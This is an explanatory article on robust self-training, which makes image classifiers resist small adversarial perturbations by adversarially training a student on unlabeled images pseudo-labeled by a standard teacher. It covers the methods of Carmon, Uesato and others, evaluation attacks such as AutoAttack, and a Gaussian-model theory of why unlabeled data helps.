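# Robust self-training: adversarial training on unlabeled images labeled by a standard classifier

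## Why does adversarial training need more images than it has?

Robust self-training trains image classifiers to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters an image to cause a mistake. It uses two classifiers. The teacher, an ordinary classifier, learns from images that people have labeled and then labels a much larger unlabeled pool. The student learns from both collections through adversarial training, which alters the images at every step to make them harder to classify. Two groups published the idea independently in May 2019. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) named it robust self-training in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, and Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) called their version unsupervised adversarial training in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* Both groups took their extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images,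 a collection of small images from the web. They were both trying to solve the same problem, which was that classifiers trained to resist alterations did so very well on their training images but much worse on new ones.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. A digital image stores the red, green and blue intensity of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Usually, the attacker may raise or lower all of these values at once, each by at most ε, the perturbation size. On the most common test set, ε is 8/255, or eight steps on that scale. The images the attacker can reach form an ℓ∞ ball around the original. Some work instead caps the overall (ℓ2) length of the change.

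Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a specified attack of a specified size. Certified accuracy is stricter because it counts only the test images for which there is a proof that no perturbation within a given radius leads to a wrong answer. A classifier can have high standard accuracy and very low robust accuracy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an ordinary network to 99.2% standard accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A simple one-step attack reduced its accuracy to 6.4%, though the perturbation size was large, at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

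Most experiments on robust self-training use two image sets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labeled subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, with 50,000 training photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, each 32 by 32 pixels. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has about 73,000 training images of digits from photographed house numbers, plus about 531,000 easier ones. The networks are mostly Wide ResNets, image classifiers in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input and the layers are wider than usual. In a name such as WRN-28-10, 28 is the depth and 10 is the widening factor.

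### Training against an attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with a minimum outside and a maximum inside:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its label, S for the set of permitted changes, and L for the loss, which is high when the network gives the true class a low probability. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. If the inner maximum were small enough on every image, no permitted attack would fool the network.

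Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a deep network, so the trainer approximates it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, shifting every value in the image by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, which gives x + ε·sgn(∇ₓL). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and pulls the image back inside the permitted range after each one. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 with a cap of 8, on a scale from 0 to 255, and then updated the weights on the altered image as if it were an ordinary training image. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They took this as evidence that PGD comes near the true maximum, at least among attacks that rely on gradients, but later tests have cast doubt on that conjecture.

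Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a different loss, TRADES, which Carmon and colleagues went on to use. In the latter's notation it reads:

$$L_{\text{robust}}(\theta,x,y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

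The expression p_θ(· | x) is the list of class probabilities that the network outputs for x, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one such list departs from another. It is zero when they agree. So the loss consists of the ordinary classification loss on the unaltered image and a penalty for the largest shift in prediction that a permitted change can produce. (The search for x′ has to begin at a small random distance from x, because at x itself the divergence is zero and so is its gradient.)

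The weight β controls the trade-off between standard accuracy and robustness. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues reported that raising it from 0.1 to 5 on a small CIFAR-10 network increased robust accuracy under a 20-step attack from 26.53% to 50.64%, but lowered standard accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust models with ordinarily trained ones, found that recent robust models lose less standard accuracy than early ones did, but that the loss is still substantial, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

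### Robust accuracy depends on the attack

An attack can fail even when a successful perturbation exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, and a better attack can only lower it. For example, the best CIFAR-10 network from Uesato and colleagues was a Wide ResNet of depth 106 trained with UAT++, the fullest variant of their procedure. It scored 63.65% under 20-step FGSM, a short form of PGD that repeats FGSM in small steps. It scored 61.10% under an untargeted PGD attack, which pushes towards any wrong class, with 200 steps and 20 random restarts. MultiTargeted, which searches separately towards each wrong class and keeps the most damaging result, lowered the score to 56.30%. The score fell by more than seven points without any change to the network, and that difference is larger than many of the improvements that papers in this field report.

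A weak attack can reverse a ranking. Zhang and colleagues tested two TRADES networks, one with β = 1 and one with a heavier penalty, β = 6. Under 20-step FGSM, the networks scored 49.14% and 56.61% respectively. In the same paper's run of the Carlini and Wagner attack, they scored 84.03% and 81.24%. The order presumably flipped because that run did so little damage that the scores mostly reflect standard accuracy, which was 88.64% for β = 1 and 84.92% for β = 6. A difference between scores measured under different attacks therefore cannot be read as progress.

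Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced part of the problem to PGD itself. Its fixed step size is a poor choice for many networks. Its usual loss also fails on very confident networks, because when the probability of the true class is close to 1, the gradient rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. When Croce and Hein divided the raw scores of one published CIFAR-10 defense by a constant, which doesn't change its predictions, PGD became far more effective.

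Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and requires no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled. The other two are FAB, which also uses gradients, and Square Attack, which queries the network without using gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten points. They recommended it as a minimal test for new defenses and did not claim that it was the strongest attack possible. It has since become the common standard. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that *VanillaBench* describes as the most widely used benchmark of its kind, uses it to rank models. Both 2019 papers on unlabeled images predate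 AutoAttack, so their original figures come from other attacks.

### The gap between training images and test images

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a standard accuracy of 87.3% on test images and a robust accuracy of 45.8% under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Uesato and colleagues point out that its robust accuracy on its training images was close to 100%. The network was evidently large enough, and the training procedure good enough, to resist the attack around nearly every training image, but much of that resistance did not carry over to new images.

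Ordinary training on the same 50,000 images gives a standard accuracy of about 96%, so a set large enough for standard recognition seems too small for robust recognition. This is consistent with *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which proved for a simple model of data that robust learning can require far more examples than standard learning. But a gap between training and test accuracy does not by itself show that more images are needed, because better regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training set too closely, might work just as well.

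Rice, Wong and Kolter tried many such techniques in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). They started from the observation that longer training seldom hurts test accuracy in ordinary deep learning, but in adversarial training, past a certain point, the loss on attacked training images keeps falling while the loss on attacked test images rises. They called this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under 10-step PGD at 8/255 peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, and ended at 48.6%. On SVHN it fell from 61.0% to 54.4%, and on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, from 37.3% to 14.5% at a perturbation size of 4/255.

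Stopping training at the peak brought the plain method of Mądry and colleagues level with the published TRADES result of 56.6%. Some of the gains credited to better algorithms apparently came from when training was stopped. The peak figures are probably slightly too high, since Rice and colleagues used the test set to choose the stopping point.

Smoother learning-rate schedules, a different network size, penalties on large weights, and two popular ways of distorting and blending the training images all failed to beat early stopping when training ran to the end. Adding unlabeled images was the one partial exception. Results then swung widely from one pass over the data to the next, but at some points the network was more robust than early stopping alone could make it. The evidence is messy, but it favors adding images over finding better ways to use the same ones.

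In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) proved that some networks can fit attacked training data almost perfectly and still do well on attacked test data, if the data are good and the classes well separated. The proof constructs such networks but does not show that ordinary training would find them. They also concluded that some gap in robust generalization is unavoidable.

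### Which part of the loss needs labels

More images are cheap if nobody has to label them. Whether unlabeled ones would serve depends on what adversarial training uses the label for, and Uesato and colleagues answered this with a short decomposition. Suppose that a classifier f gives a wrong answer on an altered image x′. Then either it was already wrong on the original x, or its answer changed between x and x′. Hence, with x′ ranging over the permitted alterations of x:

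$$\Pr[\exists x' : f(x') \ne y] \;\le\; \Pr[f(x) \ne y] \;+\; \Pr[\exists x' : f(x') \ne f(x)]$$

The first term on the right is the classification loss, and the second is the smoothness loss. The label y appears only in the classification loss, so one can estimate the smoothness loss with an unlabeled image, the network and an attack.

The smoothness loss also accounts for most of the error. The network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 54.2% of attacked test images. It misclassified 12.7% before any attack, so the other 41.5 points come from images that it classified correctly until they were altered. Zhang and colleagues call the share of such images the boundary error, and adding it to the error before the attack gives exactly the error under attack. Measuring the boundary error requires labels, because one must know which images the network originally classified correctly. The smoothness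 loss counts every image whose predicted class changes under attack, including those misclassified from the start, so it is slightly less precise but needs no labels. The TRADES formula has the same structure, with the label y only in its first term, and Zhang and colleagues remark that unlabeled images could therefore improve the estimate of the second.

Labels are still needed to tie stable predictions to the right classes. A classifier that gives the same answer to every image has a smoothness loss of zero but is useless. In a two-class example that Zhang and colleagues construct, such a classifier is wrong half the time. The classifier with perfect standard accuracy has an even higher robust error, because an attacker can fool it on every input.

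Semi-supervised learning, which combines labeled and unlabeled data, offers several ways to do this. Self-training is among the oldest. A teacher classifier trained on the labeled images assigns each unlabeled image a class, called a pseudo-label, and a student classifier then trains on all the images. Pseudo-labels can be wrong, and in ordinary recognition the student learns the teacher's mistakes along with its correct answers. Carmon and colleagues observed that the adversarial setting is different because the labeled images alone are enough to train a teacher that is accurate but not robust. Uesato and colleagues also hypothesized that the unlabeled images help mainly through the smoothness loss. If so, a truck mislabeled as a car is still somewhat useful, because the student can learn to keep its prediction stable under small changes to that image.

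## How does robust self-training work, step by step?

Ordinary self-training trains the teacher and the student the same way. Carmon and colleagues used a different loss for each, because only the student has to withstand an attack.

### The three steps

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the labeled images with labels y₁, …, yₙ, and let x̃₁, …, x̃ₘ be the unlabeled ones. The procedure begins by fitting the teacher to the labeled images with the ordinary classification loss:

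$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The teacher then gives each unlabeled image x̃ⱼ a pseudo-label ỹⱼ, the class it finds most probable. It does so once, before the student's training starts, and the pseudo-labels never change afterwards. Finally, the student minimizes a robust loss over both collections:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\text{robust}}(\theta, x_i, y_i) \;+\; w \sum_{j=1}^{m} L_{\text{robust}}(\theta, \tilde{x}_j, \tilde{y}_j)$$

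For adversarial training, L_robust is the TRADES loss with β = 6. The weight w sets how much one pseudo-labeled image counts relative to one labeled image. A value below 1 makes sense when the unlabeled images come from a different source or their labels are less reliable.

The teacher doesn't need to resist attacks, because nobody attacks the images it labels. Only its standard accuracy matters, and robust training would lower that. The teacher of Carmon and colleagues had a standard accuracy of 96.0% on CIFAR-10, against 84.9% for the published TRADES network, which was trained to be robust. If those rates carried over to 500,000 unlabeled images, the standard teacher would mislabel about 20,000 of them and the robust one about 75,000. A standard teacher also takes much less compute to train. The student, however, must be trained with the robust loss. When Carmon and colleagues trained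 a student on the same images with the standard loss, its standard accuracy was 96.4% and its robust accuracy was zero.

### One update on CIFAR-10

The teacher and the student were both Wide ResNets of type WRN-28-10. Each batch for the student contained 128 labeled and 128 pseudo-labeled images. The unlabeled pool was ten times as large as the labeled one (500,000 images against 50,000), so each pseudo-labeled image appeared a tenth as often as each labeled one. Carmon and colleagues obtained w = 0.1 through this sampling, with no explicit factor of 0.1. Over 39,000 updates, training used each labeled image about 100 times and each pseudo-labeled image about 10 times. On SVHN, where the extra images are all relevant to the task, they drew every batch from a single pool, which amounts to w = 1.

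Suppose a batch contains an unlabeled image that the teacher labeled as a truck. The program crops the image at random and may mirror it, as it does with every training image. The student computes its class probabilities, which might be 0.7 for truck, 0.2 for car and 0.1 for everything else. The classification loss is −log 0.7, or about 0.36.

The attack then uses PGD, with ten steps of 0.007 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and a cap of 8/255, about 0.031, on the total change. It searches for the alteration that moves the student's prediction furthest from the original one. Suppose the student gives the altered image 0.4 for truck, 0.5 for car and the same 0.1 for the rest. The divergence between the two predictions is about 0.21, and with β = 6 it adds 1.25 to the loss, for a total of 1.61. The optimizer averages these losses over the batch and adjusts the weights to reduce them.

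If the teacher had wrongly labeled the same image a car, the classification loss would have been −log 0.2, again about 1.61. The penalty for instability would still have been 1.25, because the attack in the TRADES loss uses the student's own prediction instead of the label.

Because of the ten attack steps, each update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training. Training the student took 28 hours on four graphics processors, and Carmon and colleagues chose 39,000 updates to limit the computation. They thought longer training would probably help, though not dramatically.

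### The version with a certificate

The attack inside adversarial training may miss the worst alteration, so a student trained in this way comes with no proof. For certified accuracy, Carmon and colleagues left the teacher and the pseudo-labels as they were and replaced the attack with random noise. The penalty for shifting predictions becomes

$$L_{\text{stab}}(\theta, x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{N}(x,\, \sigma^2 I)}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

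which is the average shift in prediction when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ falls on every pixel value. They used σ = 0.25, about 64 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, so the noise is far larger than a typical adversarial change. Sampling noise is much cheaper than running an attack, and this student could train for 156,000 updates.

At test time, the student classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most frequent class, a method called randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning class has probability p above one half under the noise, no alteration with ℓ2 length below σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.96, this limit is about 0.44, which is just enough to cover every change of up to 2/255 per pixel value on a CIFAR-10 image. Because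 p is estimated from 10,000 noisy copies, the certificate for any one image has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

### Unsupervised adversarial training

Uesato and colleagues wrote their loss as L_sup + λL_unsup, where L_sup is the adversarial training loss of Mądry and colleagues on the labeled images. They proposed two forms for the unlabeled part. The one with fixed targets, UAT-FT, also relies on a teacher:

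$$L^{\text{FT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \max_{x'} \; -\log p_\theta(\hat{y}(x) \mid x')$$

Here ŷ(x) is the teacher's pseudo-label and x′ ranges over the permitted alterations of x. Uesato and colleagues describe UAT-FT and RST as nearly equivalent, apart from the choice of adversarial loss. RST's loss trains the student to give the pseudo-label on the unaltered image and similar answers on altered versions of it, while UAT-FT's loss trains the student to give the pseudo-label on the altered image itself. The attack in UAT-FT also uses the pseudo-label. If the teacher labels a truck as a car, the attack pushes the image even further from "car", and the student must learn to answer "car" there. A mistake by the teacher therefore affects both the attack and the student's target in UAT-FT, but only the target in RST.

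UAT-OT, the form with online targets, needs no teacher:

$$L^{\text{OT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \max_{x'} \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

The target is the student's current predicted probabilities for the unaltered image, so it changes as the student learns. The symbol θ̂ stands for a copy of the current weights that the optimizer treats as constant. The loss therefore pushes the prediction on the altered image towards the prediction on the original, and not the other way round.

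Maximizing this divergence directly worked less well than a simpler attack, which tries to change the student's prediction from its top class for the unaltered image to any other class. Uesato and colleagues suspected that maximizing the divergence sometimes pushes the search in the wrong direction. If the top class is more probable at the random starting point than on the original image, the search can increase the divergence by making that class even more probable, which doesn't change the student's prediction.

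UAT++ combines the two forms. It applies the loss of Mądry and colleagues to both labeled and pseudo-labeled images and adds the online loss on all of them, weighted by λ = 5. To save computation, it reuses the altered image from the first attack for the online loss.

### Training without a teacher

Two other groups worked on the same problem in 2019, and both used the model being trained to label the unlabeled images. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) used the same kind of loss as UAT-FT, but with labels from the current model. At every step, the model classifies the unaltered image, an attack alters the image to lower the model's probability for that class, and the model is trained to predict the class anyway. The total loss is the ordinary adversarial loss on labeled images plus λ times this loss.

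They tested the method by removing most of the labels from CIFAR-10. With 10,000 labels left, robust accuracy under a 7-step attack rose from 37.48% without the unlabeled images to 42.48% with them, at λ = 0.3. Adversarial training on all 50,000 true labels reached 49.99%, so the unlabeled images recovered two fifths of the accuracy lost by removing labels. With 5,000 labels left, the images recovered only 3.0 points out of about 19.5. A 7-step attack is weak, so these figures are probably too high. Robust accuracy was still rising at λ = 0.3, the largest value in the results, but training had trouble converging above 0.5.

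Najafi, Maeda and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data*, avoided choosing a single label. For each unlabeled image their algorithm runs a separate attack for every possible class y, as if y were the true label, and records the resulting adversarial loss J(y). The attacker has no fixed limit but pays a penalty that grows with the size of the alteration. Each class then receives the weight

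$$q(y) = \frac{e^{\lambda J(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\lambda J(y')}}$$

and the model trains on all the classes in these proportions. In this formula λ is usually negative, so the classes that the model can defend most easily count most. With λ = −1 and only two classes, losses of 1 and 2 would give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. As λ falls towards minus infinity, all the weight goes to the class with the lowest adversarial loss. At zero every class counts equally, and a positive λ favors the classes with the highest losses. Najafi and colleagues call negative values optimistic and positive ones pessimistic, and they argue that pessimism is the safer choice when the model is a poor match for the data.

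Soft labels preserve some uncertainty about each image's class, but running one attack per class takes a lot of computation. With ten classes and a tenth of the images labeled, the method can require up to 9.1 times as much computation as the supervised method. A faster version considers only the classes with the lowest ordinary loss, and Najafi and colleagues were somewhat surprised that it often did better than the full version. In their experiments, the method was more robust than ordinary pseudo-labeling and training on the labeled images alone. On SVHN, it also beat virtual adversarial training, a semi-supervised method that penalizes changes in prediction under small perturbations. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it matched virtual adversarial training under one of two attacks and did worse under the other.

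### Fixed labels against moving ones

A fixed pseudo-label keeps any mistake the teacher made throughout training, whereas one that changes with the student can improve or get worse. The most direct comparison comes from Uesato and colleagues, who kept 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10 and treated up to 32,000 other training images as unlabeled. UAT-FT and UAT-OT performed about equally with few unlabeled images. With many, UAT-FT was clearly better on CIFAR-10, but the two stayed close on SVHN.

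UAT++ beat both UAT-FT and UAT-OT. With all 32,000 unlabeled images, it gained 21.7 points of robust accuracy under 20-step FGSM over training on the labeled images alone, while UAT-OT gained 12.9. So online targets are useful, but as an addition to fixed labels. They may help partly by reducing overfitting. By the end of training, UAT-FT correctly classified nearly 100% of its training images under attack, while the two variants with online targets stayed below 80%.

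Carmon and colleagues ran a different comparison, with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and their 500,000 unlabeled images. They adapted virtual adversarial training by penalizing unstable predictions on every image and using the classification loss only on the labeled ones:

$$\sum_{i} L_{\text{standard}}(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \beta\Big(\sum_i L_{\text{reg}}(\theta, x_i) + w\sum_j L_{\text{reg}}(\theta, \tilde{x}_j)\Big) + \lambda_{\text{ent}} \sum_j h\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}_j)\big)$$

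L_reg is the instability penalty from TRADES, and h is the entropy of a prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes. With λ_ent = 0, this objective is the RST objective without the classification loss on pseudo-labeled images, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the teacher's pseudo-labels. Carmon and colleagues measured robust accuracy at 8/255 with a 40-step PGD attack and five restarts.

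| Training | Network | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only | WRN-40-2 | 52.1% | 81.3% |
| Consistency only, λ_ent = 0 | WRN-40-2 | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| Consistency only, λ_ent = 0.1 | WRN-40-2 | 52.9% | 77.9% |
| Consistency only, λ_ent = 0.6 | WRN-40-2 | 43.4% | 60.0% |
| Consistency only, λ_ent = 3.0 | WRN-40-2 | 15.4% | 19.1% |
| TRADES, labeled images only | WRN-34-10 | 55.4% | 84.9% |
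| Consistency only, λ_ent = 0 | WRN-28-10 | 56.5% | 83.2% |
| RST | WRN-28-10 | 62.5% | 89.7% |

On the larger network, the consistency-only method reached 56.5% robust accuracy and RST reached 62.5%. Without pseudo-labels, the half a million extra images improved robust accuracy by barely one percentage point over TRADES. RST also did better at every certified radius in the noise-based version.

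The entropy term was meant to help by rewarding confident predictions, which discourages the model from spreading its probability evenly over the classes for every unlabeled image. But robust accuracy fell steadily as the term's weight, λ_ent, rose. At 3.0, half the weight the original method would suggest, accuracy was not far above the 10% expected from guessing. A plausible reason is that the term rewards confidence in any class, right or wrong. A model that confidently put all the unlabeled images in one class would have no entropy and no instability on them, so only the labeled images would add to its loss.

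### Why the pseudo-labels helped

Carmon and colleagues offered two possible explanations for the six-point gap. Accurate pseudo-labels may give the student a good direct signal about each image's class, or a robustly trained model may never become accurate enough on unaltered images to learn from its own predictions.

Their figures suggest that the direct signal matters more, because the instability penalty alone produced little of the benefit in this experiment. Subtracting robust from standard accuracy gives the share of test images that a network classifies correctly until someone alters them. This share is nearly the same for the consistency-only network (26.7%) and RST (27.2%), so RST's whole advantage came from classifying more unaltered images correctly. That is some evidence against the hypothesis of Uesato and colleagues that unlabeled images help mainly through the smoothness loss.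 However, β trades standard accuracy against stability, so another value might have divided the gain differently.

There is less evidence that the problem is the inaccuracy of the student's own predictions. The consistency-only network misclassified 16.8% of unaltered test images at the end of training. Uesato and colleagues found that the robust accuracy of UAT-FT hardly changed as the teacher's error rate rose from 7% to 23%, so fixed labels about as accurate as the network's final predictions would probably have worked well. However, their experiment used far fewer images, and a student makes many more errors early in training than at the end, so inaccuracy may still account for part of the gap. Even mediocre labels also add some information about what the image shows, which matching a prediction to itself does not.

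Carmon and colleagues ruled out some technical causes. Holding the prediction on the unaltered image constant, as the original virtual adversarial training does, made no difference on the smaller network, and neither did changing the weight of the unlabeled images. A weak training attack wasn't the cause either, because they used the same ten-step attack for the consistency-only network as for RST. Weak attacks can ruin robustness. When Zhai and colleagues cut their training attack to a single step, robust accuracy with 10,000 labels dropped to 2.27%. Uesato and colleagues also found a one-step version of virtual adversarial training 6.4 points worse than UAT-OT on CIFAR-10.

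### Collapse to uniform predictions

Moving targets can also fail completely. Uesato and colleagues found that the online loss worked on unlabeled images only if they held the target constant during each update or also trained on fixed pseudo-labels. Otherwise, the model learned to give every class the same probability on those images. It scored well in training, but its accuracy on test images was close to chance even without an attack.

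The loss allows this because, when the optimizer can change both predictions, the easiest way to make them agree is to flatten both. The classification loss on labeled images should prevent that flattening, but a large network can memorize those images and treat all others differently. The test results suggest the network did so, since it treated new images like the unlabeled ones.

The collapse is not inevitable, however. The consistency-only network of Carmon and colleagues had neither safeguard when λ_ent was zero, and it still reached 83.2% standard accuracy. They had 50,000 labels and filled half of every batch with labeled images, which may have prevented the collapse, but nobody has isolated the cause in these experiments. Uesato and colleagues warned that they had examined the collapse less carefully than their main results and that it might be specific to their setup. A fixed pseudo-label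 prevents this collapse in any case, because a uniform prediction over ten classes incurs a classification loss of about 2.3 on every image with a label, right or wrong.

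## Why can unlabeled images stand in for labeled ones, in theory?

A teacher's information about the classes comes entirely from the labeled images, so it is not obvious why training on its pseudo-labels should produce a better student than training on those images alone. The clearest explanation comes from a model of data simple enough to solve by hand. Schmidt and colleagues used this model in 2018 to prove that robust learning can need more examples than standard learning, and both 2019 papers on unlabeled images used it to show that the extra examples don't need labels.

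### The two-class Gaussian model

Each example is a list of d numbers, x, with a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One class scatters around a mean vector μ and the other around −μ:

$$x = y\mu + z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise z is independent in every coordinate and has standard deviation σ. The learner has to find μ, and the attacker may shift every coordinate by up to ε. Carmon and colleagues set the scale as follows:

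$$\|\mu\|^2 = d, \qquad \sigma = (n_0 d)^{1/4}, \qquad 0 < \epsilon < \tfrac12$$

A typical coordinate of μ therefore has size 1. The number n₀ controls the noise and is roughly how many labeled examples a learner needs to do clearly better than guessing. The original version by Schmidt and colleagues corresponds to an n₀ of about 1.

A linear classifier with weights θ answers with the sign of θᵀx. The simplest way to learn θ is to multiply each example by its label, so that both classes point the same way, and take the average:

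$$\hat\theta = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i$$

This average equals μ plus noise of standard deviation σ/√n in each coordinate. Two quantities then determine how well any linear classifier performs:

$$s = \frac{\mu^\top\theta}{\sigma\|\theta\|}, \qquad a = \frac{\epsilon\|\theta\|_1}{\sigma\|\theta\|}$$

The first, s, is an average example's distance from the decision boundary, in units of the noise. The second, a, is how much of that distance the attacker can remove. The worst attack moves each coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, so a depends on ‖θ‖₁, the sum of the weights' absolute values. The standard error is Q(s) and the robust error is Q(s − a), where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t.

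### Why robustness takes more examples

With n labeled examples, and d much larger than n₀, s comes out close to

$$s \approx \Big(\sqrt{n_0/d} + n_0/n\Big)^{-1/2}$$

With n₀ labels, s is about 1, which gives a standard error of about 16%. But robustness requires s to exceed a, which can be as large as ε√d/σ, or ε(d/n₀)^{1/4}. This bound grows with the dimension because the attacker can shift every coordinate slightly, and the shifts add up. While n is small, s is roughly √(n/n₀), so it reaches the largest possible a only when n is about n₀·ε²√(d/n₀).

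Schmidt and colleagues proved that this is close to the best possible. In their version, a single labeled example gives a standard error of at most 1%, but reaching a robust error of 1% takes a number of examples proportional to ε²√d. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every learning method, linear or not, has an expected robust error of almost 50%, the same as always giving one answer. Their proof uses only one perturbation per class, so an attacker could succeed without seeing the classifier. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) extends the gap to a wider family of Gaussian models.

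Some kinds of data have no such gap. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which each coordinate is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 needs no more than standard learning does, because rounding erases small perturbations. Adding such a rounding step to a network sharply reduced the number of training images it needed on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are nearly black and white, but this shortcut isn't available for color photographs.

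### What averaging does to wrong pseudo-labels

Suppose that a teacher with error rate p labels m unlabeled examples, and that the student averages them as if the labels were true. Each unlabeled example is x̃ⱼ = yⱼμ + zⱼ, with a true label yⱼ that nobody has recorded. Multiplying it by the pseudo-label ỹⱼ gives

$$\tilde y_j \tilde x_j = (\tilde y_j y_j)\,\mu + \tilde y_j z_j$$

The product ỹⱼyⱼ is +1 when the teacher is right and −1 when it is wrong, so over many examples it averages (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. The student's weights are therefore

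$$\theta_{\text{student}} = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \tilde y_j\tilde x_j \;\approx\; (1-2p)\,\mu \;+\; \text{noise of standard deviation } \sigma/\sqrt m \text{ per coordinate}$$

Wrong pseudo-labels cancel some of the right ones. This makes the estimate of μ shorter but hardly changes its direction, and the length of θ has no effect on a linear classifier's answers. Only the ratio of signal to noise matters. It is proportional to (1 − 2p)√m for the student and to √n for a classifier trained on n true labels, so the two classifiers are equally good when

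$$m = \frac{n}{(1-2p)^2}$$

If the teacher mislabels 10% of the images, the student needs about 1.6 times as many examples as it would with correct labels. At 25% the factor is 4, at 40% it is 25, and at 50% no number of examples is enough. Below 50%, the student can become much better than its teacher because it averages the noise of thousands of examples. The teacher's weights average the noise of only a few, which makes them a poor estimate of μ.

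The pseudo-label and the noise in x̃ⱼ are not independent, because the teacher computes the label from the noisy input. Carmon and colleagues handled this by rotating the coordinates so that the first axis points along the teacher's weights. The pseudo-label then depends only on the first coordinate, and the noise in the other d − 1 coordinates averages out just as it would with true labels. Some bias towards the teacher's direction remains however many examples the student is trained on, but it is negligible when d is large.

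### A worked example

Let n₀ = 10, d = 10 million and ε = 0.25, and let μ be the vector of all ones. Then σ = (10 × 10⁷)^{1/4} = 100, so the noise in each coordinate is a hundred times the size of the signal. A classifier built from the true μ would still make almost no errors, because the average example would lie 31.6σ from the boundary and the attack could move it only 7.9σ closer.

A teacher trained on 10 labels has s = 1/√(0.001 + 1), which is almost exactly 1, so its standard error is about 16%. The attack subtracts about 6.3 from s, so s − a is about −5.3 and an attacker can fool this teacher on practically every example.

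No other method would succeed with 10 labels either. If μ is drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, an inequality in the proof of the lower bound shows that any method's average robust error is bounded below by almost exactly 50%. The bound depends on the random draw, because if μ were fixed at the all-ones vector, a learner that happened to guess that vector would need no data.

For a robust error of 0.1%, s − a must reach 3.09. The attack removes at most ε√d/σ = 7.91 units, so s = 11.0 is enough. Solving 1/11.0² = 0.001 + 10/n gives about 1,400 labeled examples. For a student of the teacher with 16% error, (1 − 2p)² is about 0.466, and dividing 1,400 by this gives about 3,000 unlabeled examples. Ten labeled and about 3,000 unlabeled examples can therefore replace about 1,400 labeled ones.

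These two figures are somewhat too high, because the attack removes the full 7.91 units only when all the weights have the same size. Using the actual weights lowers them by about 30%. The guarantees that Carmon and colleagues proved are much more cautious, especially for unlabeled data:

| Examples for a robust error of 0.1% | All labeled | Unlabeled, in addition to 10 labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate with the actual weights | 970 | 2,080 |
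| Estimate with the largest possible attack | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| Number in the proved guarantee | 2,500 | 180,000 |

### The two theorems on self-training

The last row of the table comes from two formal results. Carmon and colleagues proved that averaging brings the expected robust error down to 0.1% or less with 4n₀·ε²√(d/n₀) labeled examples. Their Theorem 2 gives the same guarantee for self-training with n₀ labeled examples and

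$$m \;\ge\; 288\, n_0\, \epsilon^2 \sqrt{d/n_0}$$

unlabeled ones. Both results require ε²√(d/n₀), which is 62.5 in the example, to exceed a constant that the theorems do not specify.

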